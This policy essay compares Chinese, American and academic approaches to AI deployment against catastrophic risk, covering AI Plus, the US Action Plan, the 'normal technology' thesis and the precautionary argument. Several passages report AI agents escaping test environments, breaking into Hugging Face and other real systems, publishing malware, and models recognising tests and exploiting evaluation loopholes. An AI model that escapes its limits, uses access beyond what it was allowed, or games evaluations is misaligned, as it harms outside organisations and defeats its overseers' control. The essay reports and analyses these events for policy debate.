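No factory wants to be the first to rely on an untried product, so the State Council wants government procurement to help. The ministries plan to use existing policies that favour the first units of new equipment, the first batches of new materials and the first versions of new software. They also encourage large state-owned enterprises to go first and open their operations to experiments. Because the Chinese government owns much of the country's heavy industry, it can create early customers in a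 way that the United States cannot easily copy.

National pilot bases are shared facilities where companies in one industry can develop and test AI applications before using them at scale. They pool computing power, models and data for problems common to many firms, and they develop technical standards. By November 2026, the planning agency was building them in manufacturing, energy, transport and health care, among other fields, according to *国家发改委：健全“人工智能+”政策体系，细化落实重点行业实施方案* (2026), a report carried by the portal Sina. Wang Ruomeng, an official at the agency, said it would also organise projects for especially dangerous or exhausting work, starting with mining, work at height and disaster relief.

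The National Development and Reform Commission's plan for energy, *Promoting the High-Quality Development of “Artificial Intelligence+” Energy* (2025), follows the same pattern. It calls for at least five specialised large models in power grids, power generation, coal, and oil and gas by 2027. It also sets targets of ten demonstration projects, 100 typical uses and 100 technical standards. The plan aims for China's AI for energy to be among the best in the world by 2030. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in China* notes that the authorities for transport and health care have also issued AI policies.

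Nearly all these goals are set as numbers of things that officials can produce, namely models, datasets and demonstrations. A ministry could meet all of them with agents that factories barely use. The manufacturing ministries do promise a system of indicators to monitor how firms apply AI, and its results would be better evidence of diffusion than the number of agents.

The progress figures that officials and Chinese media highlighted in 2026 have a similar weakness. Jiang said in July that worldwide downloads of Chinese models had passed 10 billion. In November, 凤凰网's *中国给AI装上“安全阀”* (2026), from the news portal Phoenix, cited a study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in which China accounted for 17.1% of global open-model downloads over a year, ahead of 15.8% for the United States. The study came out in late 2025, so it mostly covers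 the period before AI Plus. These figures are evidence that developers around the world want Chinese models, but they don't measure how many Chinese hospitals and factories use AI or how close the country is to 70%.

### What AI Plus means by safety

Safety is the last of the State Council's supporting measures. Under this measure, the Council lists the risks of opaque "black-box" models, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and algorithmic bias. It calls for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies, with rules graded by type and level of risk. It does not mention engineered pathogens or lasting loss of human control there. The manufacturing plan's security section is similar, covering deepfakes, the protection of training data, attacks on industrial algorithms and a scheme for sharing risk information.

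Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology translates this measure's heading as "Boost security capability levels". The Chinese word for "security" here is 安全 (*anquan*), which means both safety, or protection from accidents, and security, or protection from deliberate harm. Translators have to choose one or use both, so an English reader may think of rogue AI when a Chinese official means hackers, or the reverse. In Chinese politics, the word also covers the security of the state and of Communist Party rule.

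Chinese officials use the term "AI security" for a full range of dangers. In September 2026, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, called for stronger AI security because advanced American models could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). His concern was about a foreign power. The only way to tell whether a Chinese policy deals with catastrophic risk is to look at the dangers it names.

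### China's warnings about loss of control

China's cyberspace regulator began naming such dangers before AI Plus. A safety framework prepared under its guidance in September 2024 did not rule out that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to this scenario and adopted a principle of preventing loss of control. According to Thorbecke (2026), *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the latest version warns that AI's development may accelerate itself.

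In May 2026, the regulator and other agencies turned part of this into guidelines for AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should be able to detect, interrupt, block and recover from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. In July, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should "always remain under human control".

These statements are useful to people abroad who want a treaty. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that campaigns to halt frontier AI development, collected some of them in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A selection made to support a treaty shows what Chinese officials are willing to say in public, but not how much weight they give those statements against growth.

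Two incidents in the summer showed that Chinese models could help investigate an AI escape and could also attempt one. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, because more restricted American models were less useful for the job. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the limits of a test environment at the UK's AI Security Institute.

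After the July incident, the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, set out the official position in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026). 钟言 wrote that loss of control is a real risk, but that the answer is "by no means" to refuse to develop or use AI. Governments should instead speed up governance while development continues. 钟言 criticised the European Union for regulating too strictly and the United States for paying too little attention to safety, and presented the break-in as proof of the American mistake.

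On 16 November, the journal itself published a much darker assessment, an essay on the problems of global AI governance titled *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*. In it, 青原 (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. 青原 also warned that during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves itself, AI might develop goals that differ from people's and could even threaten human survival. The most worried Western researchers hold very similar views.

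The author recommends red lines, early-warning systems, and AI that always stays under human control, but also "reasonable" room for industry to experiment and full use of AI's value to the economy. The author would start international cooperation with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust for the harder ones. That may be realistic, since the author thinks rivalry has already made joint risk assessment difficult, but it would delay cooperation on the danger described as a threat to survival.

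### Whether China still treats catastrophic risk as secondary

On 3 November, Wang announced that China would speed up its AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Developers and operators would have to manage risks better and disclose incidents and vulnerabilities. The planning agency also promised to make the rules easier on companies through transition periods, compliance guidance, and regulatory sandboxes, where firms can test products under relaxed rules and official supervision.

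Much of this was not new. The State Council had promised in its AI Plus opinions to advance AI legislation. In May, MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reported that the Council had put a comprehensive law on its agenda for the year, and Jiang had promised in July to speed up the work. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature included an AI law in its plans for both 2025 and 2026, but no official draft appeared. China still had no national law specifically on AI on 4 November, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) from the business news outlet Caixin (财新网).

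China does have some binding rules, however. A 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision, although it does not spell out duties for companies. Since 2023, companies have also had to pass a security assessment and register with the cyberspace regulator before offering many generative AI services to the public. The US federal government has no comparable requirement. China's checks deal mostly with content, but the government could add tests for dangerous abilities to them.

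Catastrophic risk is no longer secondary in speeches and diplomacy, though it may still be in other respects. Wang said in November that no single company, industry or country could solve AI safety, and called for joint standards and shared warnings, according to 新浪财经's *国家发改委：人工智能安全挑战需要各国共同面对* (2026). A government that saw loss of control as science fiction, or as only an American problem, would have little reason to make this appeal.

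Catastrophic risk still ranks below deployment in China's policy and law. Ministries, funds and state companies have instructions to meet numerical adoption targets by set dates. The promise to keep AI under human control has no date, and Wang did not say what test result should prevent a model's release. China once treated catastrophic risk as a minor subject and now treats it as a serious one that must not slow deployment. The text of the AI law will show whether that changes, especially if it makes testing for dangerous abilities a condition of release.

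### The American AI Action Plan

The Trump administration also combines adoption with a race for the best models. The opening of the federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan*, published in July, says that America must have the most powerful AI systems and also lead in applying them. The plan identifies "limited and slow adoption", especially in large organisations, as the main obstacle to realising AI's potential.

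The administration wants a "try-first" culture to speed up AI adoption. Regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration would help set up sandboxes for new tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would bring together companies, researchers and officials in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture to agree standards and measure how much AI raises productivity in realistic tasks. Measuring productivity is better than anything in China's targets, because it would track results. The defence department and intelligence agencies would also compare how fast America and its rivals adopt AI in their national-security bodies.

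Deregulation is the other part of the policy. Under the plan, federal agencies should find and remove rules that hold back AI, and may limit AI funding for states with burdensome regulation. But the plan attributes slow adoption not only to complex regulation but also to distrust and "a lack of clear governance and risk mitigation standards". A hospital, for example, may want more rules if it does not know who is liable for an AI's mistake.

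The plan also keeps a good deal of frontier safety work. It calls for a research programme on interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control, and resistance to attack, because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. It supports biosecurity measures, a wider system of evaluations, and assessments of frontier models for national security risks, with a role for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The testing is voluntary for developers, so its effect depends on their cooperation.

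Since then, federal policy has moved further towards deregulation. The plan had said that Washington should not interfere with states' right to pass prudent AI laws, but in December 2025 Trump signed an executive order to curb state AI laws, partly by having the justice department challenge them in court. An executive order alone cannot repeal a state law, and California, Colorado, Connecticut and Illinois were pressing ahead with theirs, according to *Trump AI Safety Fears Dismissed Over China Race* (Mills, 2026). In June 2026, the government did restrict foreign access to frontier American models, but that restriction does not limit how developers build them.

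In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers warned that AI could lead to human extinction. Laboratory staff, members of Congress and the EU called for limits, but Trump said he had no such concerns (Constantin, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, 2026). Two days later, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger (CNA, *Trump says 'very negative forces' raising exaggerated concerns over AI*, 2026). He issued another executive order on AI that month. He has also moved to rename the technology "super intelligence" (Talking Points Memo, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’*, 2026). A bill in Congress to ban superintelligence has not become law.

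In the same month, however, Trump and Xi agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next talks planned for November, as 凤凰网 reports. In 2025, the Action Plan had treated China almost entirely as a competitor. By making the agreement, the two governments acknowledged that an incident in one country may concern the other, though the agreement does not restrain either country's developers.

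### The argument from rivalry

Trump's main reason for rejecting heavy regulation is China. Mills reports that Trump puts the American lead at about a year and does not want to lose it. Critics object that this reasoning weakens restraint everywhere, because each government cites the other as its reason for going faster. A safety measure that each would accept if the other did too then starts to look like surrender. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) argues that once the United States treats technological primacy as a matter of national security, officials can oppose any slowdown as strategically dangerous.

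*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a mathematical model of teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Safety takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The variable *e* measures enmity between teams, and when it equals 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

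Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader's safety level is *s*, the follower must cut its own to just below *s* − Δ to overtake. It then scores about *s* − Δ, compared with (1 − *e*)*s* if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the level of enmity. Overtaking is worthwhile whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so the highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (*e* = 1), safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.25, safety rises to 0.8 and the chance of disaster falls to 20%.

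These numbers are only illustrative, but the formula offers another way to read Trump's argument. A larger lead allows more safety, because the leader can use part of it for precautions and still finish first. If the United States really is a year ahead, it has time for a few months of testing. By the same formula, talks with a rival are worthwhile even without enough trust for a treaty, because less hostility makes both sides safer.

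The model assumes that the first team to finish wins everything, and Ding's theory matters most to the dispute because it challenges that assumption. If power comes from decades of adoption, there is no single finish line, and developers have much less reason to cut corners at the frontier. If AI that improves AI can turn a short lead into a permanent one, the model is more accurate and the fear of falling behind is more justified. But the winner's system would then also be more dangerous, whether or not the winner could control it.

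The objection to a frontier race also doesn't automatically apply to sector deployment, since a hospital that adopts a diagnostic tool does not make a frontier developer less careful. It applies when governments use adoption to justify weaker rules for frontier developers as well, or when so many services depend on a model that nobody dares to switch it off. The American plan runs some risk of weakening those rules, because it aims to cut red tape for both development and deployment. China's targets for agents could lead to that kind of dependence.

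Supporters of racing reply that rivals will not wait. There is evidence for this in both China and the United States. Thorbecke writes that Beijing has called some of the warnings "fearmongering" and sees calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. The state-owned *Global Times* described Anthropic's appeal for a slower pace as a "Cold War" tactic. If American companies alone stopped for a year, Chinese developers would probably use the time to catch up. People who worry that an authoritarian state would misuse the most capable models therefore have a reasonable objection to such a pause.

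The reply is strong against a pause by one country. It is much weaker against testing before release or reporting accidents, which take far less time, and it does not apply to an agreement that binds both sides. It also does not explain why a rival would want to lose control of its own systems. Thorbecke wants both countries to slow the race and to open direct channels through which their companies and researchers can share safety information. Such sharing needs less trust than a pause, because a warning about how an agent escaped its test environment helps the country that receives it without requiring the sender to stop work.

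## The case that AI is a normal technology

Indian economists defend deployment by citing scarce resources, while Chinese and American officials cite competition with each other. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give some of the same advice for a different reason. They doubt that AI differs enough from earlier technologies to need drastic measures against catastrophe. They explained why in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University.

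Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a normal technology, meaning that it is a tool people can keep under control without scientific breakthroughs and that its largest effects will take decades to arrive. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the term does not imply that AI is minor. They oppose the view that AI is something like a separate species, which may become far more capable than people and escape their control.

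### From invention to diffusion

The forecast of slow change starts from a distinction between stages. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use. The scheme draws partly on Jeffrey Ding's work on great powers. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the last part of the process in two and match each stage with a measure of progress.

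| Stage | Example | Measure of progress | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding around the same ideas |
| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much the product helps users | The gap between what a model can do and what it does reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning curves and safety |
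| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic indicators | Changes to organisations, laws and norms |

People often use a measure from one stage as evidence about another. A model that passes the bar exam has done well on a benchmark, but a lawyer's daily work differs from answering exam questions. Surveys of how many people use AI can also mislead about how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

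In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can offer a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight. But almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

Those figures are now old. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, the share of firms using AI rose from 8.7% in 2023 to 20.2% in 2025. That is rapid growth, but about four in five firms still did not use AI.

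### Why safety-critical work changes slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays in work where mistakes are costly. They looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to predict what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or a child is at risk of abuse. Most relied on decades-old statistical methods. More complex models are harder to test for every situation in which they may be used. A sepsis-prediction tool from Epic, a hospital software company, looked accurate in the company's own checks, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

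Some systems also have to learn from experience in the real world. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved in a similar loop, with each version collecting road data for the next, but the process took more than two decades because developers could not safely test thousands of cars that still drove poorly. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same difficulty in drug testing and economic policy, where learning something new means experimenting on people.

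The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) is the most detailed rebuttal. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up its own development and soon surpasses people. They point out that a teenager learns to drive in a few months, and conclude that self-driving cars took decades to develop because current AI needs far more data than a person does. Future AI, they add, may not need so much.

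They are probably right about learning, but learning accounts for only part of the delay. A regulator knows roughly how teenagers drive because society has a century of experience with them. A car that learned to drive in an afternoon would still need many miles of safe driving before a cautious regulator approved it.

### Control at the point of use

Narayanan and Kapoor think the people and organisations that use AI should exercise most of the control over it. One reason is that a model rarely has enough information about its situation to determine what is safe. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a shopkeeper from a fraudster. Defences work better at the receiving end, in email filters, web browsers and staff training, where software or a person can identify the message's purpose.

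This makes them sceptical of relying on alignment, the effort to train models to have the aims their developers intend. They accept that alignment makes models more useful and deters casual misuse, but consider it too brittle to stop a determined attacker. They also reject the opposite extreme of having a person approve every decision, because the person soon starts approving everything without scrutiny, or the firm loses business to a less careful rival. That leaves ordinary techniques, such as monitoring a system and giving it only the access its task requires. In their 2025 guide, they wrote that control without alignment did not seem "particularly hard".

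The arrangement relies heavily on hospitals, banks and their sectoral regulators. Many will need help, and some harms will not fall within any one regulator's field.

### Resilience instead of restriction

For catastrophic risk, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend building society's resilience, an idea they developed in May 2026 in a second essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue against the alternative, nonproliferation, which would restrict who may release or obtain capable models to keep dangerous capabilities from spreading.

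Nuclear nonproliferation works, to the extent that it does, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to get. AI has no true equivalent. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* identifies advanced chips as the closest one, since one Taiwanese company makes most of them. Controlling chips can slow the training of new models, but it does little about an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

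Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would therefore have to restrict open-weight models, then access to commercial ones, and eventually license each release. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, these restrictions could all fail at once, and a society that had relied on them would have few other defences.

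People who see AI as a normal technology propose practical defenses. Governments could reduce the risk of cyberattacks by paying for AI-assisted security testing of schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and by rewarding people who report flaws in those systems. They could reduce the risk of biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to find gaps in the safeguards by trying to make harmful compounds with AI. Most of these measures would help even if the attacker didn't use AI.

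The history of the internet gives Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Computer worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and people responded with better software and faster repairs, without restricting who could own a computer. Defenders also gained from automated tools that find flaws faster than any person can. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that attackers had the upper hand for a time, when 15-year-olds could take down leading websites. Society can tolerate a few years like that when the damage is to websites, but not when an engineered pathogen is causing it.

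They support some measures aimed at frontier models, including transparency rules, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. They also think testing before release, if done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They object to measures that restrict companies on the basis of anticipated harm, burden toolmakers because of what criminals might do, or bypass normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification they demand.

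Resilience has a political weakness, which "AI as Normal Technology" discusses openly. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the US federal government is not good at these things. Restricting a handful of companies is easier. The paper does not estimate what it would cost to protect every hospital and power grid, so its claim that resilience would be far less burdensome than nonproliferation is hard to check.

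There is also an economic case for the spending. RAND, an American research organisation, treats managing AI risk as one of five races between nations, along with the race to adopt AI. A country's net gain from AI is its benefits minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption.

### What deployment-first governments can take from this

Narayanan's advice to policymakers in his slides is "Improve resilience, promote diffusion". He wants governments to promote diffusion more than innovation, and to invest in whatever becomes more valuable as automation spreads, including AI literacy, workforce training, open data and energy. This fits India's preference for applications over frontier models and China's shared testing facilities for industry. It also gives governments without a domestic frontier developer a reason to think their countries are not left out.

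The thesis weakens the claim that any delay would do great harm, because a few months of safety testing matter little if the benefits take decades to arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to remain controllable partly because of safety rules. In their guide, they wrote that many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external" to the technology. A government that removes those limits to speed up adoption makes the thesis less likely to be true in its own country.

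Narayanan warns of both "hasty adoption" and "runaway bureaucracy". A strategy that puts AI into hospitals without paying to defend their computers heeds his warning about bureaucracy but not the one about haste. According to the legal review site Jotwell, the argument against drastic intervention does not extend to laws on deepfakes, lost jobs or environmental damage.

### Three objections

Critics have most often attacked the forecast of slow adoption. Members of the AI Futures Project think Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users, when the boldest determine how fast AI spreads. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals' involvement, and a rise in AI use among legal professionals from 19% to 79% in a year. They think AI spreads easily because it resembles a human assistant, and lawyers and politicians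 already know how to work with assistants. AI agents strengthen this argument because they can operate software that a firm already has.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such surveys count trivial uses. American Medical Association figures show that most doctors used AI, but often to transcribe notes. Only about 12% used it for help with a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is too large for both surveys to be measuring the same thing, and neither measures how often doctors followed the advice. Narayanan and Kapoor's main concern about agents is reliability. In February 2026, their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, announced a paper that measures how far agents' reliability falls short of their capability.

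The AI Futures Project has a better argument, which is that its forecast depends mainly on adoption by AI developers, governments and armed forces, and developers face few of the barriers that slow hospitals. Attackers face even fewer. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded in May 2026 that attackers do not have to wait for an organisation to change its habits. Slow diffusion is therefore a reason to expect employment to change gradually, but it offers little protection against misuse.

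Rapid progress in capabilities raises a second difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor say they never expected progress to stall, so a better model does not refute them. This is fair, but it makes the thesis hard to test. One prediction that can be tested is that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026), from the forecasting platform Metaculus, ten professionals and the ten best AI systems finished in a statistical tie on general forecasting questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in spring 2025. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but the professionals' advantage disappeared within about a year.

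*AI Is Not Normal Technology* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the simpler criticism that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but this would not show that AI is like earlier technologies. The essay still accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, because avoiding delays to defence is even more important if AI is not a normal technology.

The guide summarizes the thesis as the claim that risks arise "when AI is deployed, not when it is developed". The hardest cases for it are harms that no user intends, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's agents exchanged tens of thousands of messages during the attack. Nobody had asked for the attack, and it began inside a developer's own test, before any customer could exercise control.

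Narayanan and Kapoor's general answer would be that OpenAI failed to control the agents, and that tighter permissions and monitoring can prevent such failures whatever the agents are trying to do. Hugging Face's use of an open-weight model to analyse the attack also supports their view that defenders need wide access to AI. They could add that an agent with access to real tools is already deployed, even in a test. But if so, the point of use is sometimes a frontier laboratory, and control at the point of use would include rules for frontier developers.

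### The restatement of November 2026

On 10 November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced STABL, a non-profit research organisation, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* and restated the view that AI is a normal technology. They call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects.

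Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One, which includes both heads of AI companies and some of the industry's fiercest critics, expects superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and institutions as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials would still take years. People who want to protect the status quo treat that delay as unchangeable, while Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing can become faster without becoming less safe.

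The word "transformative" is less of a change than it may appear, because the 2025 essay already applied it to electricity and the internet. The larger change concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In 2025 Narayanan told the publisher O'Reilly that even this would follow the usual pattern. The guide from that year explained that the essay barely discussed it because outside bottlenecks would remain, although a footnote conceded that self-improving AI would make the thesis more likely to be wrong. In November 2026 recursive self-improvement was the first item on STABL's research agenda, and the authors wanted early warnings of it.

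Their evidence so far is reassuring. They assigned frontier agents open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models, which is sensible because such results can go out of date in months.

Their assessment of society's defences has also become more urgent. In his World Bank slides, Narayanan summed up preparations for catastrophic risk as "We have work to do but we're on track". Kapoor and colleagues now call resilience the "most neglected" part of the defences against AI and want it to become central. A government can therefore no longer cite them to justify postponing work on catastrophic risk.

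### The Mila guide

People who are more worried about AI now recommend resilience too. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, December 2026) introduced a short guide for policymakers that three researchers had written with support from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The paper begins with the escapes of agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. Governments usually assess a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. For many AI risks they can estimate neither with confidence, partly because of evidence gaps that the International AI Safety Report documents.

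Governments must therefore choose between acting on weak evidence and waiting for better evidence that may come too late to prevent the harm. The guide recommends reducing society's vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and keeping the ability to change course, none of which requires an accurate forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience because they expect AI to resemble earlier technologies, while the Mila guide favours it because nobody can be sure it will. Uncertainty is the stronger reason, since it does not depend on being right about superintelligence. But it also gives a government less reason to rule out restrictions. If officials cannot say how likely a disaster is, limits on the most dangerous models may be worth having alongside resilience.

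### Present harms and displaced attention

Some critics also object to the catastrophic-risk agenda because they think talk of extinction draws attention away from people AI already harms, such as applicants rejected by a biased system, victims of deepfake fraud, and those who cannot use a public service after it moves to a chatbot. eTrade for all's *How can we deal with AI risks?* describes extinction threats as dominating "the global narrative" and calls for equal attention to nearer risks. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, considers AI's problems widespread and multiplying, but finds no "digital demon" among them.

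Even if a government accepts this, it may be wrong to put deployment first, because deployment causes many of these harms. In *Governing with AI*, Régis and Martin-Bariteau warn that unless officials redesign their institutions first, AI is more likely to entrench bias and opacity in government than to improve fairness. They recommend redesigning services around real problems before adding AI, and buying AI jointly with other public bodies to gain bargaining power over suppliers.

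Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using survey experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. Throughout, participants were more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

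This is good evidence about public opinion just after people read a headline. It cannot show how ministers and foundations divide their limited time and money. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, described a related problem, which is that quarrels between rival camps confuse lawmakers and weaken society's ability to deal with AI at all.

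Recent policy also offers little evidence that concern about catastrophe displaces attention to present harms. The New Delhi Declaration left out catastrophe but did not give that space to present harms. In India, alarm about frontier models may even have helped put deepfakes, an ordinary harm, on the agenda for a new law.

Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the political left has largely refused to engage with what AI could become, though it might be expected to defend workers and minorities. A movement that dismisses the technology as hype will have little influence over how employers and governments use it.

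## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

People who put catastrophic risk first want working safeguards for frontier models before developers train or release more dangerous models. Few of them object to AI in clinics or on farms. They accept that caution at the frontier may delay some benefits but think the delay is worth it. Some of them now run or work for AI companies. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders believe the risk of losing control of AI is urgent enough to justify slowing development soon.

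### The argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Frontier models may help people to cause harm that crosses borders, or may cause it themselves.
2. Some of this harm would be irreversible.
3. Safeguards take years to build.
4. Conclusive evidence of the danger may not arrive until the harm does.

It follows that a government that waits for conclusive evidence may act too late.

There is already some evidence of cross-border misuse. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had thwarted what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations the company disrupted over eight months, including attempts at cyber and biological misuse. These cases show that people try to use frontier models for serious harm, but none was a catastrophe.

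Whether a harm can be reversed depends on its type. Nobody can recall an engineered pathogen once it is spreading, and a lasting loss of control over AI is irreversible by definition. Most cyberattacks do damage that can be at least partly undone. A hospital can restore its records from a backup, for example, although patients may die while the system is down.

The claim about safeguards is well supported for loss of control. Cotra, who works at the evaluator METR, calls the science of this risk "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. In July 2026, Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed the assessment of loss-of-control risk as a research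 priority. Once researchers find a good method, a government still has to write it into law and train people to apply it.

The premise about late evidence is harder to establish because it depends on how suddenly capabilities improve. If each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, smaller accidents will come first and there will be time to respond to them. AI that speeds up its own development would leave less time. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its share filing that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

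Together, the premises are a good reason to start work on safeguards early. They are a reason to put that work ahead of sector deployment only if the two compete for the same money, staff or time. They also don't determine how much a government should give up for a given reduction in risk.

### The evidence dilemma

The Mila guide describes a choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it is too late, which is known as the "evidence dilemma". Frontier AI makes the dilemma worse because models change faster than researchers can study them, so a careful study of one model may appear after its successor is in use.

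*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the main international attempt to establish the facts. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the series. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to its advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed, with full discretion over the content. They made no specific policy recommendations because their task was to summarise the science. They called the overall trajectory of general-purpose AI "deeply uncertain", according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published*.

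The experts divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, such as harm to the labour market and to human autonomy. They reported that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools have high potential for misuse, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Many such tools are specialised scientific software, so a policy limited to general-purpose frontier models would miss them. The experts also noted that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The tests did not prove that the models were dangerous, but researchers can hardly run the experiment that would settle the question.

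Loss of control is in the same category as ordinary malfunctions, such as false answers and faulty code. Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time could not permanently escape human control, but were getting better at working autonomously. They also found that models were increasingly able to tell tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. This matters for the precautionary argument because a model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safe until after its release.

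The report came out on 3 February 2026, several months before the incidents that changed the debate.

### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped and broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records of cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. Meta and Google had similar cases.

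The four Anthropic incidents happened during exercises in which a model attacks a fictional target to retrieve hidden data. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malware to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was not.

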